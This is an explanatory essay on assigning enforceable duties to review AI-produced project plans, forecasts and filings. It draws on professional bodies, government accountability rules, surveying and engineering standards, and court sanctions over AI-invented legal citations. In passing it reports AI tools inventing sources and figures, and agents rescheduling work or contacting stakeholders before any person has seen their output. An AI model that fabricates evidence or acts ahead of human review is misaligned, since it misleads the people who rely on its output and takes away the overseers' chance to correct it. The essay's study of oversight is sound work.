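# Who Checks the AI's Work in Projects, Programmes and Portfolios: Assigning Review Duties That Can Be Enforced

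## Plans, forecasts and filings, and the people who answer for them

In project management, human review of AI output, commonly called "human in the loop", means that a person must check or approve what an AI tool produces before anyone relies on it. Project teams now use these tools to draft schedules, forecast costs and completion dates, and prepare documents for regulators, courts, clients and funders. In *Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), an early article on the subject for working project managers, the Project Management Institute (PMI), a US professional body, advised more human intervention for more complex tasks. That advice leaves open who should do the review. On a large project, dozens of people could do it, and they differ in what they know, what they can check, and what happens to them if the output is wrong.

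### Projects and the people in them

A project is a temporary undertaking, with its own management, that delivers one or more objectives in stages. A programme co-ordinates several projects and related work towards a larger outcome. A portfolio is all or part of what an organisation invests in to meet its objectives. These definitions closely follow Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, the UK government's list of project terms. For a hospital trust, refitting one ward would be a project. Moving all cancer care to a single site, with a new building, new software and retrained staff, would be a programme. The trust's portfolio would include that programme, a new car park and the trust's payroll system.

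Six roles recur on projects of any size. Government Project Delivery, the civil service's project profession, defines most of them in its functional standard, which sets out mandatory and advisory practice for government projects. The entry for planners and cost engineers follows industry usage.

| Role | What the holder does | Usually answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (in UK government, the senior responsible owner) | Owns the business case, the written justification for the spending, and secures the benefits it promises | A sponsoring body; on a major government project, ultimately Parliament |
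| Project manager | Runs the work day to day and delivers its outputs | The sponsor |
| Planner or cost engineer | Builds the schedule, or estimates and tracks the cost | The project manager |
| Project, programme or portfolio management office (PMO) | Sets methods, does analysis and collects reports across projects | The managers it supports |
| Portfolio board | Chooses which programmes and projects to fund, reorder or stop | The organisation's head or executive board |
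| Assurance reviewer | Tests whether the work is under control and likely to meet its objectives | Whoever commissioned the review |

Assurance can come from people close to the work or far from it, and the labels can mislead. *Assurance Practitioner Guidance* (2026), from the Association for Project Management (APM), the UK professional body, describes two models that number these people in opposite directions. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, line management is the first line, and internal audit or outside experts are the third. In APM's own model, the first level is the sponsor's and includes internal audit, and the third is the project office. A "first" check can therefore be done by a team's own manager or by an auditor from outside the team. Major government projects get reviews from people further from the work. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation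 Authority (NISTA) describes its reviews as independent and carries them out on behalf of the accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for a department's use of public money.

### Three kinds of output and how they fail

AI tools produce much of their project work as plans, forecasts and filings, and each type tends to go wrong differently.

A plan sets out what work to do, in what order and by when. The order depends on dependencies, the links that stop one task from starting until another has finished. An AI tool can leave out part of the scope or get a dependency wrong. Suppose the trust's planner asks a tool for a schedule for the ward refit. In the draft, the ceiling goes up in week nine, the pipes above it are pressure-tested in week ten, and there is no task for moving the patients out. A competent planner might well catch the ceiling error. The missing move is harder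 to spot because every task listed may look reasonable. Someone has to compare the plan with the scope document, or with the schedule of an earlier refit, to notice it.

A forecast estimates what the work will cost or when it will end. Its usual faults are false precision and stale data, and neither is visible in the figure itself. Suppose a tool gives the trust's cost engineer a figure of £48,316,200 for the new cancer building. If comparable buildings have cost anywhere from 15 per cent less to 15 per cent more than the forecasts made at this stage, the figure supports only a range of roughly £41 million to £56 million. If the tool also drew on a cost ledger that closed in June, before the steel supplier raised its prices, the middle of that range is too low.

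In 2025 Government Project Delivery announced an early warning tool for users of its central reporting platform. The tool uses historical data to predict when a project might need to change course. Such predictions can be hard to check. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for the civil service on the quality of analysis, describes AI models as usually "black boxes", meaning that a reader can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot easily see how the model got from one to the other. A checker who cannot retrace the calculation, as she could in a spreadsheet, has to compare the result with something independent of it.

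A filing is a document that an outside body will rely on, such as a planning authority, a regulator, a court or a funder. The typical faults in AI-drafted filings are invented sources and figures nobody can trace. PMI's 2024 article lists "invented data" among the failings of generative AI. Suppose a consultant uses a chatbot to draft the flood statement for the trust's car park. The planning authority receives a peak run-off figure of 340 litres a second, credited to a 2019 drainage survey that never took place. The figure may be about right, but no one at the trust can show where it came from. The team can fix a bad schedule while it is still inside the project, but an official outside the project may already have acted on the flood statement.

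### Checking, approving and answering

To verify an output is to test it against evidence outside it, such as source documents, past data or an independent calculation. To approve an output is to decide to use it, and a person can do that without having verified anything. (The Analysis Function uses "verification" more narrowly, for checking that analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and keeps "validation" for whether the analysis suits its purpose. An outside test of an AI output may need to do both.)

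Government practice separates checking from approval, at least on paper. Government Project Delivery requires projects to schedule assurance reviews before significant decisions, such as signing a contract or passing a gate, the formal point at which someone decides whether the next stage can start. Reviewers give the decision makers an assessment but don't make the decision. The Analysis Function likewise separates the assurer, who checks a piece of analysis, from the commissioner who asks for it and the analyst who does it, and names the approver as a further role.

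Responsibility, accountability and liability also need to be distinguished, because people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility means having the task to do. Accountability means having to answer for it, which the government glossary defines as having to justify actions or decisions to a person or body with greater authority. Liability means facing the legal consequences, for instance when a court awards damages.

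Government Project Delivery's guide for senior responsible owners distinguishes strictly between responsibility and accountability. Several people can share a responsibility, but only one person can be accountable, and that person cannot delegate the accountability. Two people in a formal job share count as one. The guide does allow tiers of accountability, so a project director is accountable for setting up the project organisation, while the senior responsible owner is accountable for its overall design and effectiveness. Similarly, the project director may take responsibility for drafting the business case, but the senior responsible owner is accountable for approving it. This division stays the same if the director drafts with an AI tool, although the owner may then be approving text that no person wrote.

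The party liable for a piece of work can differ from both the person responsible for it and the person accountable for it. In the car park example, the consultant who ran the chatbot was responsible for the draft, the trust's sponsor may be accountable for the decision to submit it, and the consultant's employer may be the one taken to court. A review duty is enforceable when someone other than the reviewer can find out whether a named person did the check, and there is a consequence if that person did not.

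Two kinds of review failure are common. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it omits, without adequate checking. Rubber-stamp approval is a sign-off that implies verification nobody carried out. The two can look identical from the outside, since in both cases the reviewer signs off and reports no errors, but a reviewer with automation bias may sincerely believe she has checked.

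APM's *AI safety in projects* gives the example of a board member who approves an AI recommendation without reviewing the evidence behind it. APM says a sign-off record that omits the basis for the review would fall short of the "meaningful human involvement" standard in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It also says the standard concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. The standard would seldom apply to a construction schedule or a cost forecast, so most project outputs need a review duty from some other source.

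### How common the practice is

In spring 2026 APM published a survey of 1,000 UK project professionals, run with the research company Censuswide. Of these, 27 per cent described AI as "fully embedded" in their workflows. The most common use was predicting project outcomes and improving forecasts, at 25 per cent, while task scheduling was at 18 per cent. APM's wording doesn't make clear whether those shares refer to the whole sample or only to the 27 per cent. If they refer only to the 27 per cent, about 7 per cent of all respondents use AI for forecasting.

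Respondents judged their own workflows, and APM's announcement does not define "fully embedded" or give the fieldwork dates, sampling method or question wording. APM also describes technology as the leading sector for adoption, yet its own figures show technology at 23 per cent, behind construction (28), engineering (25) and financial services (24).

A larger survey suggests shallower use. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) drew on 3,148 responses that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) collected worldwide in the first quarter of the year. Among the construction respondents, 39 per cent said that their organisation was running early pilots, 19 per cent reported regular use in specific processes, and under 1 per cent reported full integration across the organisation. APM's respondents described their own workflows, while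 the RICS respondents described their organisations, and a person can use AI heavily in an organisation that has not integrated it. Geography does not obviously explain the gap, because the RICS survey found the UK to be the most cautious region. APM's 27 per cent is probably best read as the share of respondents who feel that AI runs through their work, and it is weak evidence of how much of a project's output AI produces.

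APM's *AI use in Project Management nearly doubles in just two years* reports that 70 per cent of project professionals surveyed in 2025 said their organisation used AI, up from 36 per cent in 2023. Among those already using it, 41 per cent named inaccuracy or untrustworthiness as a challenge. Filings are part of the growth in use. Storey and colleagues single out the extra compliance work under the UK's Building Safety Act as a clear early use for AI. One of their respondents worried that newly qualified colleagues were already using the tools and "blindly trusting" them.

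Reviewers have begun to use AI too. Government Project Delivery has developed Assure Assist, a tool that suggests lines of enquiry to teams reviewing major projects, and reports that it was 92.5 per cent accurate in identifying appropriate ones. An earlier account of the tool, then called Scout, described its accuracy in terms of mimicking human judgement. The figure therefore seems to measure how often the tool agrees with human reviewers, rather than how well it finds a project's problems. AI may soon both draft the plans for some government projects and suggest the questions that reviewers ask about them.

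### Four answers to the question of who should check

Some people would give the review duty to the manager or sponsor who leads the project and already answers for everything else it produces. Others want a qualified professional to check the output and sign for it, putting their professional reputation at risk. They can cite the AI standard that RICS (2026) brought into effect for its members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026. A third group wants a checker from outside the team who has no stake in whether the output is accepted, much as the Analysis Function requires the assurer and analyst to be independent of each other. Sceptics argue that people cannot meaningfully review every output at the rate machines now produce them, and would focus instead on sampling outputs and controlling the tools.

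## The view that the project leader should answer for AI outputs

The project management bodies all want a person, not a tool, to answer for decisions based on AI outputs, and they generally expect that person to be the project leader. They are less specific about what the leader should do before accepting an output.

### What the professional bodies ask for

PMI's *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026) is the longest statement of the position, at 275 pages. PMI (2026) released it on 9 June and said it built the standard around human-in-the-loop oversight "at every stage". PMI's public descriptions only outline the contents, so they show what the standard covers better than what it requires.

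The standard's eight principles concern strategic value, risk, governance and compliance, people and culture, ethics and professional responsibility, stakeholder engagement, optimisation and innovation, and data quality. Its five "performance domains", or areas of practice, are managing stakeholders' expectations, defining the scope for AI, designing systems for quality and reliability, carrying out strategic AI goals, and managing risk and uncertainty. Pirozzi (2026), in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management*, calls the principles the "normative backbone" of the rest. He contributed to the standard, and he expects that managing AI-supported work without reference to a recognised standard will become increasingly hard to defend. If he is right, clients and employers may come to judge a manager's competence by the standard, even where no contract mentions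 it.

*The New AI Standard* (Walch, 2026) criticises reactive review, in which someone looks at an output just before it goes out, or only when it seems questionable. Walch, who directs PMI's work on AI engagement, wants organisations to settle three things in advance: where human judgment is mandatory, the escalation paths for uncertain or incomplete outputs, and who is accountable for decisions that AI informs. PMI also lists practices for deciding when to accept a recommendation and when to override it, but its descriptions of them don't include the criteria. A planner could not learn from them whether a forecast 10 per cent above last month's calls for an override, an escalation or neither.

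Trunin reports in *The new PMI AI standard, chapter by chapter* that the standard's fifth chapter sets out who is responsible for what, from data scientist to sponsor to project manager. Trunin sells software for controlling AI systems, and his summary gives no details of the allocation. PMI's own descriptions do not assign any particular check to a role. Walch lists "Who is accountable for decisions and outcomes?" among the questions an organisation should ask, which suggests that PMI leaves much of the answer to each organisation.

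In its ethical guidelines for members, the International Project Management Association (IPMA, 2025) wants one designated individual always to be accountable for AI-related decisions, and it treats the project manager as the "ultimate decision-maker". For high-stakes areas it suggests a "human authority checkpoint", where the AI's output counts only as advice and a person decides. But IPMA only asks managers to "consider" having a checkpoint and doesn't say what the person there should examine, so a manager could read the AI's recommendation and accept it because it sounded right.

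IPMA may require extra training after a minor or unintentional violation, issue a formal warning for a worse one, and consider suspending someone's membership or certification for serious or repeated violations. It also describes the steps from an anonymous report to a formal investigation. A suspension could badly hurt a manager whose job depends on the certificate, but it wouldn't affect one who never joined. IPMA also doesn't define failure to check an output as a violation, so an investigator would have to work out what checking the manager owed.

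APM sets out its position in articles and in *AI in the Boardroom*, a paper based on a summit of senior project leaders in autumn 2025. *AI in the Boardroom* argues that AI suits labour-intensive tasks and that people should remain responsible for decisions. One contributor, Sanj Bhayro of the software company Asana, divides the work by stage. For instance, AI can suggest priorities and staffing for a person to approve, and it can draft the project brief, which a person finalises before starting the work. APM's *Guarding human agency* also warns of "automation blindness", its term for something close to automation bias.

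APM's article on AI safety also proposes testing every significant AI-assisted decision by whether the team can document the basis on which a competent person reviewed the output and exercised independent judgement. This is the closest any of the three bodies comes to describing a review, but APM doesn't say whether the project manager would count as competent.

### Two governments that name an owner

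The UK government is more exact about who answers. *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (Government Project Delivery, 2026), a policy note in force since 1 April, sorts senior responsible owners into three tiers. The first tier leads projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, and the second leads other projects large enough to need Treasury approval. Owners in both tiers answer personally to Parliament. Departments must publish the appointment letters of the first tier, and *GPD-PN 04/26* (Government Project Delivery, 2026) extends that duty to the second. Owners of smaller projects answer within their department, and their appointment letters are optional.

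Schofield and Singh's (2026) letter, *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme*, sets out the terms for an official at the Department for Work and Pensions. The programme is meant to improve services for about 20 million people. The owner may approve spending of £5 million and can move agreed milestones if the delay does not disrupt the programme's outcomes. Substantial rescheduling and changes of scope need the programme board's agreement. The owner must refer problems they cannot resolve within those limits to a named director general. They must also report honestly and on time to NISTA, and select committees can call them to explain decisions. The letter ends with a signed acceptance of personal accountability.

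Nothing in the letter concerns AI, so the owner would presumably answer for an AI-drafted forecast just as for an analyst's. Two details complicate the idea of a single owner. The programme's business case includes the department's "Strategic Reference Architecture", but the chief digital and information officer is accountable for designing and deploying it. And the appointment took effect in April 2025, but under the letter the owner's accountability to select committees starts only on 30 June 2026.

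The model does not cover portfolios. Government Project Delivery forbids departments to use the letter for portfolio-level appointments, because no senior responsible owner directs a portfolio. If a portfolio board used AI to rank its programmes, it would have to make someone other than a senior responsible owner accountable.

Australia's model assigns accountability by AI use case. Version 2.0 of the federal government's AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Implementation* (2025). Under the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*, agencies have 12 months from that date to name an "accountable use case owner" for each AI use within the policy's scope. They must keep a register of these owners and share it with the DTA every six months. The owner must assess the likely impact of the use, monitor it and revalidate the assessment when required.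 The DTA's *Standard for accountability* lists the register's minimum fields, including the owner's name and email address, the risk ratings and, for high-risk uses, the dates of the last and next reviews.

An Australian owner therefore answers for the use of a chatbot to draft tender documents, and only indirectly for each document it drafts. The DTA also allows agencies to split this accountability between roles, and recommends that they consider sharing it with their technology staff. In an AI statement collected by ANU Cybernetics, one department says it gives each use both an executive sponsor and a business owner. The UK rule, by contrast, is that accountability cannot be shared.

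Many project outputs may fall outside the Australian policy. The DTA deliberately leaves out incidental and lower-risk uses. The policy covers a use if, for example, failure could cause "more than insignificant harm", or if the AI will materially influence administrative decisions. It would probably not cover a schedule for repainting an office, but it could well cover a cost forecast for a new hospital. Another criterion covers outputs that may significantly affect the public "without human review". An agency could avoid that criterion by promising a review, and the criterion doesn't specify what the review must involve.

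### The case for a single owner

When several people could check a document, each can reasonably assume that someone else has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Suppose the hospital trust's planner sends the AI-drafted schedule for the ward refit to the PMO, expecting the project manager to read it closely later. The PMO checks its format. The project manager sees that the PMO has passed it, and the sponsor sees that three colleagues have handled it. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody has noticed that the schedule has no task for moving the patients out. A single accountable owner cannot make the same assumption, because the duty belongs to no one else.

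The owner also already makes the decision, so no new post is needed. Government Project Delivery gives the accountable person the authority to approve or veto. A sponsor who doubts a forecast can postpone the funding decision or pay for a second estimate, while a junior planner can do neither and may find it awkward even to raise doubts. The sponsor also has a long-term reason to care, because a senior responsible owner remains accountable for past decisions after the project ends.

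The argument depends on the owner seeing a decision before it takes effect. AI agents can carry out several steps on their own, so the owner may not see it in time. APM gives the example of an agent that reschedules resources or writes to stakeholders before the project manager has seen its output. The manager might still have to answer for the result without having had a chance to prevent it. APM therefore wants such systems to have a defined scope, a way for people to override them and an audit trail.

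### What the owner cannot judge

The main weakness of this view is that making someone accountable for an output does not give them the technical knowledge to check it. A sponsor with a background in hospital finance can read the whole ward schedule without noticing that the ceiling goes up before anyone has pressure-tested the pipes above it. She is even less likely to know whether 340 litres a second is a plausible run-off figure for a car park.

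APM's *Leading in an age of cognitive risk* reports that around two-thirds of project managers say they have not had enough training on AI tools. More training would help them recognise an invented source or ask how old a tool's data is, but it wouldn't teach them technical subjects such as drainage.

The bodies' own guidance shows this difficulty. IPMA wants "qualified human professionals" to control critical decisions that AI influences, but also wants the project manager to be the ultimate decision-maker. For a flood statement, these are likely to be two different people. The DTA asks only that owners have the relevant skills or can get access to them, though it expects more of those who own high-risk uses. The Department for Work and Pensions made a specialist officer accountable for its IT architecture, which solves the problem of knowledge but adds a second owner.

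Holding a sponsor to account after a bad forecast may make the next sponsor more careful. But even a careful sponsor who cannot test a forecast has to rely on someone else's word or on the tool itself.

### Delegating the check

Defenders of the single owner can reasonably reply that the owner can delegate the checking and keep the accountability. Government Project Delivery provides for this by letting the accountable person decide how much responsibility each of the others has. The Scottish Government's *Senior Responsible Owner* guidance has the owner appoint a few experts to the project board for advice and assurance, while the owner keeps ultimate responsibility for delivery. Sponsors have long worked this way, leaving others to check technical details such as the load on a bridge's cables.

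The reply succeeds only if the owner delegates a particular task. If the owner asks, "Can someone look over the forecast?", the recipient has to decide what to check, and a busy recipient may check very little. The senior responsible owner's letter is a useful model because it sets out the holder's powers and their limits. As Government Project Delivery points out, it also gives the appointee a chance to raise concerns before signing. A delegated check needs similar terms, though the owner could set them out in an email. The table applies these terms to the AI forecast of £48,316,200 for the trust's new cancer building. The details in the table's last column are invented for illustration.

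| Term | In the programme owner's letter | In a delegated check of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A named programme and its objectives | The version of the forecast that will go to the trust's board |
| Person | A named official, who signs to accept | A named cost engineer who has estimated similar buildings, and who agrees to do it |
| Method | The government's standard for project delivery | A separate estimate from the current cost ledger and the final costs of similar buildings |
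| Limit of authority | Spending of £5 million; limited rescheduling | May pass the forecast if the two figures are within 5 per cent, about £2.4 million |
| Escalation | To a named director general | To the sponsor, if the gap is wider or the engineer cannot trace an input |
| Reporting | Quarterly, to NISTA | To the sponsor, before the board meets |
| Time | A full-time role until the programme closes | Two clear working days |

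Without the method, the engineer could honestly report that she had looked at the figure and it seemed fine. Without the limit and the escalation route, she might find a £6 million gap and the sponsor might still present the original figure, because nobody had told her she could hold it back.

The sponsor still has to choose a capable reviewer, give her the time, read what she finds and then decide. But he no longer needs to know how to price a building. He can ask which ledger she used and how far apart the two figures were. If she never opened the ledger, he knows that nobody has tested the forecast. He still has to trust her competence, and a professional qualification of the kind RICS regulates is one possible reason to do so.

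### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many project teams record who does what in a RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and roles across the top. The letter where they meet shows whether that role is responsible for doing the task (R), is accountable for it (A), must be consulted (C) or must be informed (I). For the ward refit, the schedule row might give the planner an R, the project manager an A, the ward's head nurse a C and the PMO an I.

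A chart like this can keep everyone from assuming that someone else is in charge. Its weakness for AI outputs is that each letter shows a person's role in a task but not how to do the task. The planner's R could cover running the AI tool, testing its output, or both.

The team could split the row in two, with one for drafting the schedule and another for checking it against the scope document. That would help, mostly because the second row's title now includes part of the method. Even so, two hospitals with identical charts could check the schedule very differently, and both checkers would seem to have done what their R requires. In one hospital, the checker compares all 140 tasks with the scope document and finds that the patient move is missing. In the other, the checker scrolls down to the completion date, sees that it falls before the winter and stops.

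The Australian register has a similar gap. It gives the DTA an owner to contact and, for high-risk uses, the date of the last review, but its minimum fields do not record what the reviewer examined.

The C, for "consulted", can mean the least of all the letters. The head nurse is probably the person most likely to notice that her patients have nowhere to go. If the planner emails her the schedule at four o'clock on a Friday, asks for "any comments" and hears nothing by Monday, he can say that he consulted her. To learn what she knows, he would have to ask where the patients will be in week one and wait for her answer.

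## The view that a qualified professional should check and sign

Supporters of professional sign-off would let a person verify a material output only if that person is competent in the subject and answers personally to a regulator or a court. An output is material if it could change a decision, a commitment or the content of a professional service. Supporters want this rule because a sponsor who delegates a check otherwise has to trust that the checker understands the subject and did the work. Surveyors, engineers and lawyers have long worked under versions of this rule, and bodies in all three professions now apply it to AI.

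### A named surveyor for each material output

RICS sets rules of conduct for surveyors, including the quantity surveyors who price buildings and track their cost. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the RICS AI standard, which has applied worldwide since March 2026.

The duty to check depends on whether an output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. The surveyor or firm asks whether the output can influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. Material outputs are typically those that affect how the surveyor's work is "rendered meaningful", such as a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, a draft of a significant part of an opinion, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

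Suppose a quantity surveyor asks a tool to summarise forty subcontractors' quotations and then writes her cost report from the summary. The report may contain no AI-written text, but the summary is material because any quotation the tool left out will be missing from her total. Using AI to book meeting rooms would normally be incidental. RICS warns in its supporting guidance, *Responsible use of AI*, that a customer-service chatbot or a tool that drafts emails to clients may be material, although both can look like office administration.

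The firm first decides whether a use is material, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision. A firm that finds a use material must record its reasons, but the standard doesn't require a record when a firm finds that a use is not material. A firm that got the second finding wrong could have no evidence to show the tribunal how it decided, so a prudent firm would record both.

The member or firm must decide in writing whether each material output is reliable enough for its purpose. An "appropriately qualified and named surveyor who accepts responsibility for its use" must prepare that decision or supervise the person who does. RICS says it wants a named surveyor partly so that someone can explain the decision later. A firm that produces outputs in bulk may check random samples instead, though it remains accountable for every output.

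The surveyor chooses how to test the output. Pullinger and Rowlands call for professional judgement, which they define as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism, but they don't specifically require a comparison with the source documents. One surveyor might compare the summary with all forty quotations, another might read it through and find it plausible, and both could sign a decision that it was reliable. The standard also doesn't call for a second person, so the surveyor who ran the tool can judge the result.

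### What clients must learn, and what a breach could cost

Before using AI in a material way, members and firms must tell clients in writing when they will use it and for what purpose. The contract documents must specify which parts of the service will involve AI, how the client can contest its use or seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. They must also describe the firm's professional indemnity insurance for AI use, if that information is available. If the firm decides an output is too unreliable to use, it must tell the client in writing and give its reasons.

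If a client asks, a firm must also explain what type of system it used, the system's limitations, how it vetted the system and what it decided about the reliability of the output. The client can use this to find out whether a named person made the decision. If the hospital trust's cost consultant is an RICS-regulated firm, the sponsor can ask to see the reliability decision behind the £48,316,200 forecast before taking the forecast to the board, though the sponsor has to know to ask.

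RICS considers its standards when deciding in disciplinary proceedings whether a member or firm acted with reasonable competence, and it thinks judges and adjudicators are likely to do the same. The law firm CMS, in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), expects the requirements to inform negligence claims. A surveyor with no written decision on file could therefore find a claim harder to defend, though the client would still have to prove that the error caused a loss.

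RICS's disciplinary decisions of 2026 include no known enforcement of the AI standard. RICS's *Decision of the Disciplinary Panel* (2026) reprimanded and fined a member who had not completed or recorded 20 hours of training. It came almost 18 months after the period it covered. RICS's *Disciplinary Panel Hearing* (2026) concerned a candidate's alleged copying of part of a qualification submission from three years earlier. At that pace, a breach in March 2026 might not produce a decision until 2027 or later, so the lack of cases is little evidence of how strictly RICS will apply the standard.

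Storey and colleagues found that 26 per cent of construction respondents and 19 per cent of commercial property respondents were unaware of the standard in the quarter it took effect. Only 14 per cent in construction and 22 per cent in commercial property described their organisations as strongly or fully aligned with it. The sample included professionals who are not surveyors, so awareness may be higher among those the standard binds.

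### The engineer's seal

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on drawings and calculations to show that they take responsibility for them. In North Carolina, engineers may seal a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. According to ethics training material from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026), this means they must have direct control and full professional knowledge of the work, have authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

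The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses the state's engineers, applied the rule to AI in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to oversee all input data, be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", and keep records of inputs, methods and validation. The engineer should also not use AI to take on work outside her established competence.

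These demands go further than RICS's. Responsible charge covers the whole development of the work, so an engineer who first sees an AI-drafted drainage design when it is finished would struggle to claim responsible charge, however carefully she then read the design. An engineer must also understand the output well enough to reproduce it, so one who could only say that a figure looked about right would not meet the requirement.

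The requirement is hard to apply to a forecasting model trained on thousands of past projects. An engineer could make her own estimate by another method, but the board does not say whether that would count as reproducing the output. On a strict reading, she could not seal work that depended on such a model. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers has similarly questioned in its newsletter whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced.

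NCEES (2025), the council of US licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, adopted a position statement on AI calling for licensed professionals to perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability before implementation". The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but told them that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. North Carolina's guidelines have a firmer basis because they interpret an existing rule. After disciplinary proceedings, that state's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, require more education or make her retake an examination.

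### The lawyer's signature

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that she has made reasonable inquiries into its legal and factual basis. Courts have held that this includes reading the cases she cites. Chatbots can invent citations in the same format as real ones, so a lawyer who only skims the draft may miss them.

One of the harshest outcomes came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put it through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After the judge ordered him to explain the false citations, he filed more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which lost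 without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

An Illinois court imposed larger sanctions in December 2025, fining a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief and had not verified a case it invented. She told the court she knew other partners would review her work. Lead counsel was one of them, but he said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. Everyone involved held a licence, yet they assumed someone else had done the check, as the planner, the PMO and the project manager might with the trust's ward schedule.

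In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel (a lawyer based in the court's area), said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Receiving it late reduced the consequences for him but did not remove his duty.

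Courts also limit how far a lawyer can delegate. In another New York case, *LiveVideo*, a lawyer let others use his electronic filing credentials to submit papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), the court treated his Rule 11 duties as "nondelegable" and referred him to its grievance committee. The court based its initial sanctions on his abdication of those duties and on the lawsuit's improper purpose, and cited traces of AI drafting as evidence of the abdication. A project sponsor may delegate the check and remain accountable, but a lawyer who signs must make sure it has happened.

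The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. According to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026), it listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Some entries record only a warning. Of the US cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers, and 116 of the lawyers' cases are flagged for a professional sanction. Among lawyers' cases that list a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

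### What a licence adds

The best argument for this view is that an expert can test an output in ways that a conscientious layperson cannot. The trust's flood statement, for example, gives a figure of 340 litres a second. If the car park covers one hectare and sheds 90 per cent of the rain that falls on it, a storm of 50 millimetres an hour would produce about 125 litres of runoff a second. The consultant's figure would need a storm nearly three times as heavy, or a larger area draining to the same point. A drainage engineer could do this sum in a minute and would then ask which storm the figure was based on, but the sponsor probably wouldn't know to ask.

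Errors in court filings show the same need for expertise. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 such errors. Fabricated citations made up 53 per cent, and an assistant with a legal database could find most of those. But 26 per cent misrepresented real cases, and finding them takes someone who can understand what a judgment decided. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for RICS, give a similar example from surveying, in which an AI summary of a lease misses how an unusual break clause affects the client.

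A licence also gives the checker a reason to resist pressure from the project. If the sponsor needs a forecast below £50 million by Friday, an unlicensed cost engineer may worry that objecting will hurt her next appraisal. A chartered surveyor has the same worry, but she also knows that signing a forecast she hasn't tested could damage her standing with a professional body that the sponsor doesn't control. She can tell the sponsor that she is not allowed to sign, and the sponsor cannot waive that rule.

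Finally, someone outside the project can investigate whether the professional did the check and punish them if they didn't. In *Flycatcher*, the judge put the lawyer under oath and questioned him about how he had prepared the brief, which no one can do to a chatbot. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) likewise says that AI "cannot be held accountable".

### Work that no profession covers

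Most project managers and many planners hold no licence. Supporters can answer that the manager doesn't need one, because the rule applies to the person who checks the output. The trust could ask a quantity surveyor to check the forecast and a drainage engineer to check the flood statement, while the project manager runs the project as before.

Professional sign-off works where one profession covers the output, but many project plans cross several. The schedule for moving all cancer care to one site combines construction, software, staff training and patient transfers, and no single licence covers them all. A nursing regulator would be unlikely to discipline the ward's head nurse over a gap in a construction schedule. The trust could split the plan among several experts, but someone would still have to check the links between their parts.

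Professional bodies may apply their standards more widely. Storey and colleagues list a project management version of the RICS standard among RICS's plans for 2028–29. The US National Society of Professional Engineers goes further in one respect, as it wants people who oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That might cover a tool that controls a crane, but is unlikely to cover one that forecasts the crane's hire cost.

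A related objection is that many plans and forecasts need no signature. Nobody seals the schedule for a ward refit, and a monthly cost forecast may go no further than the project team. The RICS duty partly answers this objection, because it depends on how an output affects the service, not on whether anyone signs or files it. A regulated firm that gives the trust a monthly forecast has to decide whether the AI output behind it is reliable, even if only the project manager reads the forecast.

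However, the duty does not apply if the trust's own unqualified planner runs the same tool. A client who found the professional check slow or expensive could avoid it by doing the work in-house or hiring a consultant outside RICS. The trust could write a similar rule into its own procedures, but the checker would then answer to her employer, without the outside regulator that justified the arrangement.

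### Whether the threat of sanctions works

Personal liability has not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, even after the first sanctions became widely known. A New York court fined lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, and the case drew wide publicity. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other professionals, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive. By Vaquill AI's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

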